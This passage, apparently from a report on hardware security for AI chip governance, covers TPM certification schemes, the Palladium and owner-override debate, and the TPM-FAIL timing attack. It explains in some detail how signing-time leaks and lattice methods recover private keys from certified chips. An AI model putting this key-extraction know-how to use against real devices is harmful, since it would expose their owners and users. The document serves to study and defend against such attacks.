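Adding the two scores also hides a distinction that would matter for AI chips. Someone with a thousand smuggled chips has to develop an attack only once but repeat it a thousand times. An attack that is hard to develop but trivial to repeat would suit them well, and it could have the same total score as one that takes weeks of work on every chip. The extreme case is a secret that all the chips share. Once an attacker has extracted it from one chip, the guide gives no points for repetition.

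### Reading the security target for the ST33TPHF2X

Collart's document is 54 pages long, and much of it is standard Common Criteria wording. The most useful part for an outsider is the boundary, which lists what the laboratory evaluated.

| Part of the system | Inside the evaluation? |
|---|---|
| The TPM's hardware and firmware | Yes |
| The instructions for using it | Yes |
| The sites where STMicroelectronics develops and produces it | Yes, up to delivery |
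| Drivers and other TPM software on the computer | No |
| The computer's firmware, which takes the first measurement | No |
| The wiring between the TPM and the processor | No |

A TPM's security can depend on its production site. STMicroelectronics creates each endorsement key in a separate security device at the factory, stores it encrypted on a server, and then writes it into the chip, rather than deriving it from a seed inside the chip. A copy of each private key has therefore existed outside its TPM, at least for a time. Anyone who stole keys from that server could imitate genuine chips without attacking one. The evaluation covers the secure production area where the server is kept, but a verifier still has to trust the company that runs it.

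The list of threats starts with the 16 in the Trusted Computing Group's profile. Most concern misuse of the TPM's commands, such as guessing passwords, importing badly labelled keys or replaying old messages. Two others, physical tampering and leakage, are close to what an AI chip would face. The profile states that the attacker who tampers with the chip may be "a hostile user". Leakage happens through side channels, where an attacker learns a secret from the chip's running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. A TPM that leaked keys through its timing would fall short of the profile.

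Collart adds two threats about updates: that an attacker installs forged firmware, or reinstalls an old version with known flaws. (Another page of the document still says that it adds no threats to the profile's. The laboratory's review did not catch everything.)

The chip's defences match this list fairly well. Damaging the protective layer over the circuit triggers a reaction. The chip encrypts its memory and internal connections, varies its clock timing to make power measurements harder to interpret, and monitors for abnormal voltages. It shuts down when it detects a physical attack.

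Collart assumes that the TPM works in an "uncontrolled environment" where nobody guarantees its physical security. This is a demanding assumption and the right one for governance, since the owner of an AI chip could keep it in a private laboratory for months. The assumption also goes beyond the TPM specification, which makes physical protection optional, so a product can follow the specification and still be unable to meet the profile.

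The profile makes only one formal assumption about the surroundings, that whoever installs the TPM follows the instructions. But it also gives the surroundings five duties, and most of the trust in an attestation depends on them:

- Somebody must configure the TPM properly and manage its settings securely.
- The computer's maker must ensure that ordinary programs cannot pass themselves off to the TPM as more trusted ones.
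- Whoever issues certificates for the endorsement and attestation keys must follow trustworthy procedures.
- The computer must send the TPM measurements that really represent the software it is loading.
- Administrators must tell users which firmware version they have and whether it has a certificate.

The duty about measurements has the largest consequences, because a certified TPM that signs false measurements has done nothing wrong under its certificate.

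The profile also lists interception as a threat and requires the TPM to offer encrypted sessions. The evaluation does not cover whether the computer's software uses those sessions, and attackers have read disk keys from the wires of computers whose software did not use them.

### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the more important certificate for selling to the US government, which requires its agencies to use validated modules for cryptography in unclassified work. Laboratories do the testing, and the US standards institute NIST runs the programme with Canada's Communications Security Establishment.

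A security target lets a maker describe its own product and claims. FIPS 140 has a fixed list of requirements in eleven areas, including key management, self-tests, user authentication and physical security, with four levels of strictness. For physical security, they are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the module needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Signs that would reveal tampering |
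| 3 | Resistance to tampering |
| 4 | Stronger resistance, including to abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature |

The laboratory gives a level for each area, and the module's overall level is the lowest of them. STMicroelectronics (2024) announced the first TPMs certified under the newest version, FIPS 140-3, with level 1 overall and level 3 for physical security. A buyer who saw only the overall level might underestimate these chips. One of the models, the ST33KTPM2X, also has a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5, according to ANSSI's *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026).

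Overestimating what a certificate covers is more dangerous than underestimating it. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous version, a module could be certified at a high level and still leak its keys, because no level required protection against side channels such as timing. If the maker claimed such protection, it had to document it and the laboratory had to test it.

The programme set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Agencies may keep modules on that list in existing systems, but new systems need modules with a current certificate. Moving a certificate to the list does not make the chip any weaker. A TPM's FIPS status can change because the standard has been replaced, just as its Common Criteria status can change because the maker has fixed a bug.

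### The consortium's own programme, and firmware TPMs

The Trusted Computing Group has a test suite for checking whether TPMs from different makers behave alike, which neither scheme mainly covers. The suite sends commands to a TPM and checks the responses against the specification. To join the group's list of certified products, a TPM must pass these tests and have a Common Criteria certificate based on the group's profile. The evidence about resistance to attack comes from the outside laboratory, since the group's own tests mostly establish compatibility.

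Firmware TPMs generally have no certificate against this profile. The profile describes a product made of hardware, firmware and instructions, typically a single chip, and requires it to resist tampering and leakage. To certify a firmware TPM, a processor maker would have to show that one part of the processor meets this requirement while the same processor runs the computer's other software.

Firmware TPMs can get other certificates. FIPS 140 also covers software and firmware, so a processor maker can have the cryptographic code behind its firmware TPM validated. Common Criteria has a profile for trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor in which many firmware TPMs run. A certificate under that profile is evidence about the protected area, but someone would still have to examine the TPM code inside it. If a PC maker advertises only "TPM 2.0", the buyer knows which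 commands the module supports but not whether a laboratory has tested its resistance to attack.

The European Commission's list of recommended profiles also includes one for a "secure sub-system" within a larger chip. This is probably a better starting point for AI chips than the TPM profile because it allows for a security block on the same silicon as the main processor, where it would be harder to remove than a separate TPM on a circuit board.

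### Recognition across borders

The Common Criteria scale goes up to EAL7, but countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) generally accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2. The limit was EAL4 until members lowered it in 2014, which may be why some papers on TPM security wrongly describe EAL4+ as the highest internationally accepted level.

France certified the ST33TPHF2X at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, but ANSSI states that other members of the arrangement recognize the certificate only at EAL2 with the flaw-handling procedure. EAL2 normally requires resistance to an attacker with basic potential, which means 16 points on the smart card scale instead of the 31 required for AVA_VAN.5. Other members can read the full report and choose to believe it, but they have not agreed to do so. European Union countries recognize the certificate at its full level because ANSSI issued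 it under a common European scheme.

The United States and Canada run FIPS 140 jointly, though buyers elsewhere often ask for it. China does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate for an AI chip would therefore have no automatic standing in China, where American export officials would most like to use it, and a Chinese certificate would have none in the United States.

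### A certificate for an AI chip

If an AI chip had a certificate like the one for the ST33TPHF2X, a verifier would know that an independent laboratory had spent a few months trying to extract the keys from a particular version of the chip, and that every attack it found would take at least a stated amount of effort. This is useful because location checks, licences and usage reports all fail if the owner can copy the key. The verifier would not know whether the chip's reports were true, because the evaluation would not cover the circuit that counts operations or the link between the security block and the rest of the chip unless a new profile included them. The certificate would also give little assurance against an attacker with a large budget. In the example above, an attack that took an expert more than a month per chip with €60,000 of equipment was hard enough for the chip to pass at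 the highest grade, and a company that wanted to unlock a few hundred smuggled chips could hire several experts. A governance profile could set a higher threshold and score the cost per chip separately. If the TPM is any guide, chip makers would write much of that profile.

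## The dispute over Palladium and owners' control

The protection profile for PC TPMs lists "a hostile user" among the attackers that the chip must resist. A public argument over whether a personal computer should treat its owner as an attacker began in June 2002, when Microsoft revealed a plan for Windows code-named Palladium. The company renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003. Much of the argument about the TPM in those years was really about Palladium, a far bigger project that needed a similar chip.

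### What Microsoft planned

Windows lets outside companies add drivers and other components that run with full control of the machine, so a malicious one can read anything. Palladium would have divided the computer in two. Windows and its programs would run on one side as before, and on the other a small security kernel, the nexus, would run programs that needed protection. LaMacchia, in *An Overview of Palladium*, the slides for a Microsoft talk in October 2002, lists four features:

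- **Isolated memory:** the processor would stop ordinary programs, and Windows itself, from reading a protected program's memory.
- **Sealed storage:** a protected program could seal data to chosen software, much as a TPM does.
- **Secure input and output:** protected connections would keep spyware from recording the keyboard or the screen.
- **Attestation:** the computer could prove to a distant party which nexus and which protected program it was running.

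Sealing and attestation depended on a new chip that would hold the computer's keys and a hash of the nexus. LaMacchia described it as a "smart-card soldered to the motherboard". Biddle (2002), a Microsoft employee who had worked on the project since 1997, wrote in *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*, a reply to critics, that TPM version 1.1 lacked functions Palladium needed and that Microsoft was trying to bring the two designs together.

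| | TPM 1.1 | Palladium |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware | One chip | A similar chip, plus changes to the processor, chipset, graphics and USB |
| What it measures | Each program in the boot sequence | The nexus, which then identifies the protected programs |
| When measuring starts | At power-on | When the nexus loads, possibly days later |
| Keeps running programs apart | No | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Yes |

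Each side accused the other of blurring this difference. Safford (2002), an IBM researcher, complained in the rebuttal *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that critics lumped the chip together with Palladium and with digital rights management (DRM), the technical limits that publishers put on how people use music, films and documents. Anderson (2003) listed the many names that companies had given these projects in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, and reported a widespread belief that the companies were confusing people on purpose. Safford was right about the chip as it stood in 2002, but a year later the separation was harder to defend because the consortium had designed TPM version 1.2 to work with Palladium.

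The suspicion about DRM also had some basis. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attended a Microsoft briefing in July 2002. According to his notes, which Hettinga (2002) forwarded to a mailing list in *Palladium summary?*, Biddle had started by asking how to protect his own data on somebody else's computer and concluded that privacy and copyright were the same technical problem. A patient who sends records to a hospital and a studio that sends a film to a customer both want the recipient's computer to enforce their rules, so a computer that can do this for the patient can also do it for the studio.

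### Lock-in and remote censorship

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought the largest effect would be on competition. In his example, a law firm replacing Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need signed permission from each of them to move those documents to another program. The firm would stay with Office, and Microsoft could raise its prices. Anderson relied on an economic argument that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to leave.

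Palladium would have made this possible. Sealing could tie a document to one company's programs, and attestation could keep the keys from other programs. But software companies would have had to choose to do this, and Anderson accepted that competition authorities might prohibit the crudest versions.

He also expected censorship. Programs would download blacklists and delete or refuse to open any file listed. Police would first use the blacklists against child pornography, litigants would then use them through court orders, and dictators would use them against dissidents. Safford replied to an earlier edition of the FAQ that the specification contained no such lists and that anyone could write a program with a blacklist, with or without the chip.

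That is true, but an owner can normally defeat such a program by altering it or running it in an emulator that feeds it false information. With attestation, the server that supplies the program's files or keys could detect this and withhold them. The chip would therefore make other people's censorship harder to escape, even though it would not censor anything itself.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, went further. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he renamed the idea "treacherous computing" because, he argued, the computer would systematically disobey its owner. In one of his examples, a boss emails an employee an illegal order, and the employee forwards it to a reporter, whose computer would not display it. He also warned that people might be unable to install free operating systems, or to run free programs on other systems.

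Microsoft's published plans contradicted this last warning. Biddle wrote that a Palladium PC would start any operating system and that the user would choose which nexus and programs to run. Stallman's warning covered "some versions" of the technology, so Biddle's promise about one version did not fully answer it. Stallman also thought a company could change the terms once people depended on its software.

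### Schoen's objection to attestation

Schoen agreed with Microsoft on more points than the other critics did. In *Trusted Computing*, an EFF report from October 2003, he wrote that all four features could improve security and that neither the TPM nor Palladium would inherently spy on people or stop them from running the programs they liked. He objected mainly to the design of attestation, which lets others penalize owners for their choice of software.

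At the time, some banks' websites claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Customers with other browsers set them to identify as Internet Explorer, and the banks could not detect the difference. Microsoft's own MSN site briefly refused rival browsers, and their users got in the same way. With attestation, such a customer could either send a true report or refuse to send one, and the site could turn them away in both cases. Microsoft did not dispute that Palladium would make this possible, and Biddle explained that a service could say, "I will only communicate with this app".

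The usual reply was that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this unrealistic, because a customer who needs the bank will send whatever the bank demands. Anderson similarly predicted that by 2008 the cost of switching the technology off might be "simply intolerable".

A year later, Schoen's *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004) added that attestation could harm competition even if nobody intended it to. A bank that relies on attestation has to decide which configurations are safe. Examining one could cost millions of dollars, so the bank will start with the most common. Previously, the makers of an unusual browser could make it compatible on their own. Under attestation, they also need the bank's approval, and the bank gains little from giving it.

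### How owner override would work

As a remedy, Schoen proposed a feature he called owner override in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a short article for *Linux Journal*. The feature would let a physically present owner make the TPM sign a report as if its registers held values the owner chose.

Suppose Ann prefers browser B, but her bank accepts only browser A. Suppose also that her computer, unlike an ordinary Windows PC, measures browsers.

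1. The bank sends a random number and asks for a report.
2. Ann's TPM holds the measurements for browser B. Without override, it signs those values and the bank refuses her.
3. With override, Ann enters her owner's password and presses a key to prove that she is at the machine. She then supplies the values that a computer with browser A would have.
4. The TPM signs Ann's values together with the bank's random number, using its genuine attestation key.
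5. The signature, the certificate and the random number are all correct, so the bank lets her in.

If a virus later replaces her browser, it cannot press the key or enter the password, so the TPM signs the true measurements and the bank notices the change. A report would therefore show that nobody had altered the computer *without its owner's knowledge*. A company could still check its employees' laptops, because the company owns them and the employees would not have the password.

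*Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argued that override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security benefits. Schoen admitted that, with override, game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and projects that spread a calculation over volunteers' computers could not rely on it to ensure correct results. He thought this acceptable because PCs had never been able to do these things.

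The legal scholar Bechtold raised several objections to override in *Owner Override*, a post on a Stanford site. Override might not prevent lock-in, since a company could seal a secret to its own program and deal only with programs that had it. It might also be illegal in some circumstances under laws against circumventing copy protection. And it would make attestation useless to every service that has to guard against malicious users, including those unrelated to DRM.

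Bechtold suggested a legal rule as an alternative. Under this rule, reports would always be true, but a company could refuse a customer's software only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not shut out Yahoo's messaging program if it was as safe as AOL's own. Bechtold recognized that the rule was weak because a company can easily invent a security reason.

In his 2004 comments, Schoen offered other technical compromises. One would give the owner the attestation key, which would have much the same effect as override. Another would let only specified, registered parties verify a TPM's reports, so that two companies could trust each other's machines without letting every website verify the reports too.

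A third was to make reports slow to verify. If each check took ten minutes of computing, a company could check 50 laptops in a little over eight hours, but a website would need about 19 years of computer time to check a million visitors once each.

The TCG's members resisted override, and the consortium never adopted it.

### The replies from IBM and the consortium

Safford defended the chip but not DRM, which he called "stupid". He corrected Anderson's claim that the chip took charge of the computer at startup and checked each program before running it, explaining that a TPM only responds to requests. Anderson's 2003 edition does describe the chip as passive, but presents this as a change in the technology.

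Safford's strongest evidence of the designers' intentions was that they had not built the chip to resist its owner. DRM needs strong protection against tampering, because the publisher does not trust the customer, and IBM's chip had no special protection against local hardware attacks. IBM had not even recorded its chips' endorsement keys, since no customer had asked it to, so outsiders could not yet verify that those chips were genuine. But this argument applied only to the products of 2002, as laboratories now certify TPMs against a hostile user with physical access. Schoen also noted that the industry alliance had mentioned DRM approvingly in a white paper as a use for the TPM.

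Anderson expected people to read data from the wires between the TPM and the processor. Safford answered that this could never reveal a private key, because private keys do not leave the chip unencrypted. That answer holds for the TPM's own keys, but not for other data that owners were relying on the TPM to protect. A TPM that unseals a disk key has to send it to the processor, and attackers have since read such keys from the wires.

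The consortium responded formally with a set of principles. Version 1.0 appeared in May 2005, according to Stanford CIS's *TCG Best Practices* (2005). In its summary, *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)*, the consortium promises to preserve privacy and owner control, and to keep users' data portable.

Schoen had seen a draft of the principles and found it too vague to settle a dispute. The draft opposed coercing people into using the TPM, except where coercion was "completely appropriate", and suggested that a bank might go bankrupt if it did not insist on attestation. Schoen pointed out that no bank insisted on it at the time. Under the draft, companies were also to refuse a configuration only for "clearly-articulated security goals", but almost any business aim can be presented as a security goal. The consortium admitted that it could not enforce the principles.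 Stanford CIS's *Comments TCG Best Practices Committee Document* (2005) was more favorable. It praised the final version as balanced and probably the best such an organization could agree on, but conceded that some of its solutions would not prevent the problems.

As another safeguard, owners had to switch the TPM on. The international standard for version 1.2, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009), lists "Opt-In" as a component of the chip. Microsoft's 2016 rule for new models ended this safeguard on most consumer PCs.

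### Privacy and direct anonymous attestation

*Microsoft Palladium*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, compared the chip's unique keys with the serial number that had drawn much protest when Intel put it into its Pentium processors. Microsoft knew of the privacy problem, and LaMacchia's slides proposed temporary "pseudo-identities", which an outside company would certify much as it certifies a TPM's attestation keys. But that company could record which temporary key belonged to which computer.

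Direct anonymous attestation, which TPM version 1.2 introduced, removes the need to trust such a company. The TPM creates a secret number, and an issuer, such as the chip's maker, signs it without seeing it. When a website asks for proof, the TPM shows mathematically that it holds a secret with a valid signature, without revealing the secret or the signature, so even the issuer cannot recognize the chip from the proof.

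The TPM can also calculate a different pseudonym for each website. In a toy version, each site has a number, and the TPM raises that number to the power of its secret and takes the remainder after division by 23. If the secret is 6, a site with the number 2 receives 18, the remainder of 2^6 = 64. A site with the number 3 receives 16, the remainder of 3^6 = 729. The first site will receive 18 again on the next visit, so it can recognize a returning customer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the two sites cannot feasibly work out that their pseudonyms belong to the same chip. If somebody extracts the secret and publishes it, any site can calculate the matching pseudonym and reject it.

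Anonymous attestation is a good answer to the privacy objection, but it doesn't help Ann, because the bank can reject her browser without knowing who she is. Schoen therefore called it "a second-best solution" for the general public and thought it would be better if nobody demanded attestations from them at all.

### Why Microsoft shelved the plan

Microsoft demonstrated Palladium in 2003 and gave developers an early version. In 2004 it announced a redesign because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs to benefit from Palladium. It also reworked the secure keyboard connection because of cost, hardware requirements and ease of use. By 2005 Windows Vista was running late, and press reports said Microsoft had scaled the plan back to BitLocker so it could ship.

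These documented reasons are practical and do not include the critics' campaign. The bad publicity may still have mattered, since software companies had little reason to rewrite their products for a feature that many of their customers distrusted. Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003) quoted Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who liked much of Palladium but feared a future in which "our computers are no longer our computers". The evidence does not show how much such warnings contributed.

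### What became of the fears

The critics' predictions were mostly wrong about the PC in the period they wrote about, but have held up better for phones and, more recently, for games.

| Fear | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Office documents open only in one company's programs | The TPM has not become a normal way of doing this |
| Companies or courts delete files remotely | Amazon deleted books from customers' Kindles in 2009, without a TPM |
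| Films and music require the chip | Publishers mostly enforce DRM by other means |
| Free operating systems stop working | Linux runs on PCs with TPMs and can use the chip |
| Services reject unapproved software | Common for banking apps on Android phones, and spreading among PC games |
| Owners cannot afford to switch the chip off | Not by 2008, but doing so now puts a PC outside Windows 11's requirements and rules out some games |

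Palladium's cancellation explains part of this. Without the nexus, a TPM's report contains little information about the programs that a website or film studio would want to check. Another reason is that PCs vary so much. Cyberax (2025), in *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, points out that nobody can calculate the correct measurements for an arbitrary PC in advance, and that a determined cheat can tamper with a computer while installing its software, leaving no clean state to compare with.

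Stallman has changed his verdict more than once. In 2015 he wrote that the TPM had "proved a total failure" as a means of enforcing DRM by attestation, and that the TPMs then in PCs were "not dangerous". In a later postscript, he wrote, "The threat I warned about in 2002 has become terrifyingly real." The postscript begins "As of 2022", but the page's change log, Stallman's *www/philosophy can-you-trust.html* (2023), shows that he added it in March 2023. He originally wrote there that the new TPM2 "really does support remote attestation and DRM", but the current text says only that it "can support DRM".

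That claim is about what the chip can do, and TPMs could already attest in 2002. Stallman's example of actual harm comes from Android. Google's Play Integrity service checks whether a phone runs an official version of the system, and some banking apps refuse to work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Schoen described almost exactly this case, with a browser instead of an app, but the Android example does not involve a PC's TPM.

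Some other critics of DRM came to want the chip under certain conditions. *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, a talk by the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012), contrasted a "lockdown" mode, in which somebody else decides what the computer may run, with a "certainty" mode, in which the chip reports what is running to the owner, who decides. BitLocker is closer to the "certainty" mode, since it works on the owner's behalf.

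Games are now the clearest example of companies using attestation to guard against PC owners themselves. Players of *Black Ops 7* must accept its remote check of the TPM to play. In 2004, Schoen recognized that most players would welcome a way to stop cheating, but that this would conflict with letting outsiders write compatible software. His example was Netrek, an open-source game that accepted only approved versions of its own program, so players could read and change the code but could not use their changes in games with others.

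### Why override would not work on an AI chip

Owner override assumes that a report should protect the owner, but a regulator who asks for a report from an AI chip wants protection against the owner. If a company had agreed to limit its training runs and then exceeded the limit, override would let it enter a lower figure, which the chip would sign. The report would look valid but be no more reliable than the company's own claim. Bechtold's objection about malicious users therefore applies to the main purpose of the feature on an AI chip.

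A location check would still work under simple override, because it depends on the timing of the reply and not on the registers. It would fail under the version that gives the owner the signing key, because the owner could copy the key to another device. Direct anonymous attestation is also a poor fit, because a regulator looking for a smuggled chip needs to know which chip is replying.

The remaining compromises would leave the chip's report unchanged but limit who receives it and how they use it. Schoen's proposal for registered verifiers could be adapted so that a chip proved its location only to an export authority, which would keep the maker or a foreign government from using the feature for its own ends. A rule like Bechtold's could restrict the authority to enforcing the export licence. Under either compromise, the chip would still report against the owner's wishes, and the owner would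 have to trust the authority to follow the rule.

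## Timing attacks on certified TPMs

The Trusted Computing Group's protection profile requires a TPM not to leak its keys through its running time, but in 2019 Moghimi, Sunar and two colleagues found a certified chip that did. In *TPM-FAIL*, they recovered private signing keys from TPMs by two makers. They requested ordinary signatures, timed the responses and computed the keys from this data, without opening a case or attaching any equipment.

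### Eight computers and four makers

The team tested eight computers on which the TPMs came from four makers.

| TPM | Kind | Computers tested | Time to sign | Key recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Firmware | Five | Depends on a secret number | Yes |
| STMicroelectronics ST33TPHF2ESPI | Discrete | One | Depends on a secret number | Yes |
| Infineon SLB 9670 | Discrete | One | Varies, with no usable pattern | No |
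| Nuvoton NPCT | Discrete | One | Constant | No |

TPMs are slow, which makes them easy to time. On one of the Intel machines, a signature took about 130 milliseconds, during which the main processor went through some 470 million clock cycles. The processor counts those cycles, so it can time the signature very precisely. The standard Linux driver would have made the timing less precise, because it waits 20 milliseconds before checking whether the TPM has finished and doubles the wait after each check. The researchers therefore wrote a driver that checks continuously. Installing it requires administrator rights, which the owner of a computer already has.

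### The one-time number in a signature

The TPMs produced signatures with ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves. Here, a curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Everyone uses the same starting point P, and *n* is the number of times P can be added to itself before the sequence repeats. The private key *d* is a secret number below *n*, and the public key is the point *d*P, meaning P added to itself *d* times. Computing *d*P from *d* is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute *d* from *d*P.

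To sign a message *m*, the TPM takes three steps:

1. It picks a random one-time number *k*, called the nonce.
2. It computes the point *k*P and keeps the horizontal coordinate, *r*.
3. It computes *s* = *k*⁻¹ (H(*m*) + *d r*) mod *n*, where H(*m*) is the hash of the message, "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *n*.

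The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anybody who receives it knows *r*, *s* and the hash, which leaves *d* and *k* unknown. If the nonce of even one signature gets out, the equation gives the private key:

> *d* = (*s k* − H(*m*)) *r*⁻¹ mod *n*

In a toy example, *n* is 101, the hash is 20, *r* is 10 and *s* is 78. An attacker who learns that the nonce was 5 can compute 78 × 5 − 20 = 370 and divide by 10 to get the private key, 37.

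Moghimi and colleagues never saw a whole nonce. They could only tell, for some signatures, that the nonce was unusually small.

### How running time revealed small nonces

Much of the work is computing *k*P, which a program does by going through the binary digits of *k*. Nonces are 256 bits long, but a random one sometimes starts with zeros, just as a random four-digit code may be 0072. A program that skips these zeros still gets the right answer but finishes sooner, so the time saved shows how many zeros there were.

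The STMicroelectronics chip seemed to process the nonce one bit at a time. Each leading zero saved about 200,000 processor cycles out of 87 million, or roughly 0.2 percent. Intel's TPM processed four bits at a time, so its signing times fell into separate clusters about a millisecond apart. Nonces in the slowest cluster had no leading group of four zeros, those in the next had one, and so on.

The researchers worked this out without seeing any source code. They loaded the TPMs with private keys they already knew, calculated the nonce used in each signature, and compared it with the time the TPM took to sign. They then checked that the attack also worked on keys that the TPMs had generated internally.

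### From small nonces to the private key

The attack works by solving the "hidden number problem", which the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan described in 1996. The problem is to find a secret number from partial information about several multiples of it. In this attack, the secret number is the private key, and the partial information is that certain nonces are small.

The toy version shows why this is enough. Suppose the attacker has three signatures and knows from the timing that each nonce was below 16. Any guess at the private key implies a nonce for each signature, (H(*m*) + *d r*) *s*⁻¹ mod 101, and the attacker can throw out every guess that implies a nonce of 16 or more. (The values of *r* are made up here instead of coming from a curve.)

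| Signature | Hash | *r* | *s* | Private keys still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 78 | 15 |
| 2 | 50 | 33 | 29 | 4 (9, 37, 65 and 82) |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 1 (37) |

For example, a guess of 9 implies nonces of 4 and 5 for signatures 1 and 2, which are allowed, but a nonce of 79 for signature 3, which is not.

There are about 2^256 candidates for a real key, far too many to try. Each signature whose nonce starts with four zero bits cuts the candidates by a factor of 16, so about 64 such signatures contain enough information to identify the key. To find it, the attacker uses the signatures to build a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which the coordinates of one point include the unknown nonces. Because the nonces are all small, this point is unusually close to the centre, and standard programs are good at finding such points.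 With about 70 dimensions, the search took the researchers around a minute.

### The Intel figures

In practice, the attack on Intel's TPM needed 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zero bits to succeed 92 percent of the time. One in 16 random nonces begins this way, so the TPM must produce about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures. At the measured rate of 385 signatures a minute, that takes a little over three minutes.

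An attacker could also wait for smaller nonces. Each one reveals more, but they are so rare that the attack takes longer:

| Leading zero bits | How often | Signatures needed | Total signings | Time at 385 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 78 | 1,248 | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 34 | 8,704 | 23 minutes |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 23 | 94,208 | 4 hours |

Without administrator rights the timings were noisier, and the team estimated that it would need about 15,000 signings.

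The leak also affected remote attestation. The researchers had the TPM sign quotes with ECSchnorr, another signature scheme, and recovered the signing key from 1,040 signings. Signing with the curve that TPMs use for direct anonymous attestation leaked in the same way, but the team tested the curve with ordinary signatures and did not attack the anonymous scheme.

### The certified chip and the VPN server

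The STMicroelectronics chip, an older relative of the ST33TPHF2X, had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ under the TPM profile and a FIPS 140-2 certificate at level 2. Moghimi and colleagues collected 40,000 signatures from it in about 80 minutes and kept the 35 fastest. They assumed that the nonce used for each of these began with eight zero bits, and recovered the key. About 156 of the 40,000 nonces should have had that many leading zeros, so the team could keep only the clearest cases.

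The attack on the STMicroelectronics chip required administrator rights on the machine. The researchers also attacked an Intel TPM from a different computer. The TPM was in a server running strongSwan, free software for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees reach a company's network from outside. The server proved its identity to each client by having its TPM sign a fresh number. The researchers' client connected, timed the reply, saved the signature, disconnected and repeated the process.

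Network delays blurred the clusters, so the attack worked better with nonces that had eight leading zeros, which stood out more. It took about 45,000 connection attempts over a little more than five hours. With the key, the client could impersonate the server to other users. The attacker had no account on the server and no access to the machine, but the network conditions were favourable. A single fast switch connected the two machines, and the busier connections of the open internet would add noise.

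### What the Infineon and Nuvoton results show

Infineon's signing times varied, but the researchers found no link between the variation and the nonce. Nuvoton's chip took the same time for every ECDSA signature. Its RSA signing times, like Intel's, varied with the key, but they seemed to reveal only a few bits, too few to recover an RSA key by known methods.

Nuvoton's good result applied only to the model the team had tested. The company later reported the same kind of leak in three firmware versions of another model, the NPCT75x. According to Nuvoton's *SA-002*, the leak affects all three types of elliptic-curve signature, including those for anonymous attestation. Nuvoton credits the TPM-FAIL research and a Common Criteria laboratory, Serma Safety & Technology, among the discoverers. So the laboratories can find such leaks, at least once they know what to look for.

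### Why the evaluation missed the leak

FIPS 140-2 did not require protection against timing attacks, so the failure that needs explaining is the Common Criteria evaluation of the STMicroelectronics chip.

The laboratory almost certainly missed this attack, rather than finding it and accepting it as hard enough. On the points table in ENISA's current guide, the attack would get 10 points for more than a month of an expert's time, 6 for a proficient person repeating it within a week, and 3 for cheap equipment. It would get no points for documents or samples, because it needed no confidential documents and only one chip. The total of 19 is well short of the 25 that the TPM profile now requires. The table may have differed a little when the laboratory tested this chip, but that is unlikely to have raised the score to 25.

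The laboratory had the source code, where a loop that skips leading zeros should be visible, so lack of access is a poor excuse for missing the flaw. The academics had to infer the loop from outside. The method had also been known since at least 2011, when two other researchers used timing and lattices to recover ECDSA keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library.

The laboratory's detailed tests are not public, so it is unknown why they did not catch the leak. One reason may be that the leak is hard to see in a routine measurement. Most nonces have at most one leading zero, and each zero changes the time by only 0.2 percent. The pattern becomes obvious when someone sorts tens of thousands of timings by nonce, but that requires knowing the key and thinking to sort them that way. An evaluator with about three months for a whole chip may have concentrated on power measurements and tampering.

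Moghimi and colleagues pointed out that this was the second time the Common Criteria process had failed to deliver the security expected of a TPM. The first involved a flaw in Infineon's key generation. They wanted evaluations that change as attacks improve, and more openness about how laboratories test cryptographic code.

### How Intel and STMicroelectronics responded

The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on 1 February 2019. Eleven days later, Intel explained that its TPM contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. Earlier versions of the library had known timing flaws, so Intel already had better code but had not put it into the TPM. Intel released a firmware update on 12 November, more than nine months after the report.

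STMicroelectronics learned of the attack on 15 May and gave the researchers a new version to test. On 12 September the researchers confirmed that it resisted the attack. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* reports that the company released firmware updates and that these were evaluated successfully with the support of the Common Criteria laboratory and the French certification body.

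As a stopgap, operating systems could have held back every TPM response until a fixed time had passed. This protects a server against a remote client but not against the machine's owner, who can remove the delay.

The repaired chip had another timing leak, this time during RSA decryption, which remained after two rounds of evaluation. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (August 2026) listed "all versions" of the ST33TPHF2ESPI as vulnerable.

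### Two flaws in the consortium's own code

The RSA leak became public because of a flaw in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes with its TPM specification. On 11 August 2026 the group disclosed two flaws in every revision of that code up to version 184. Intel security researchers had found both.

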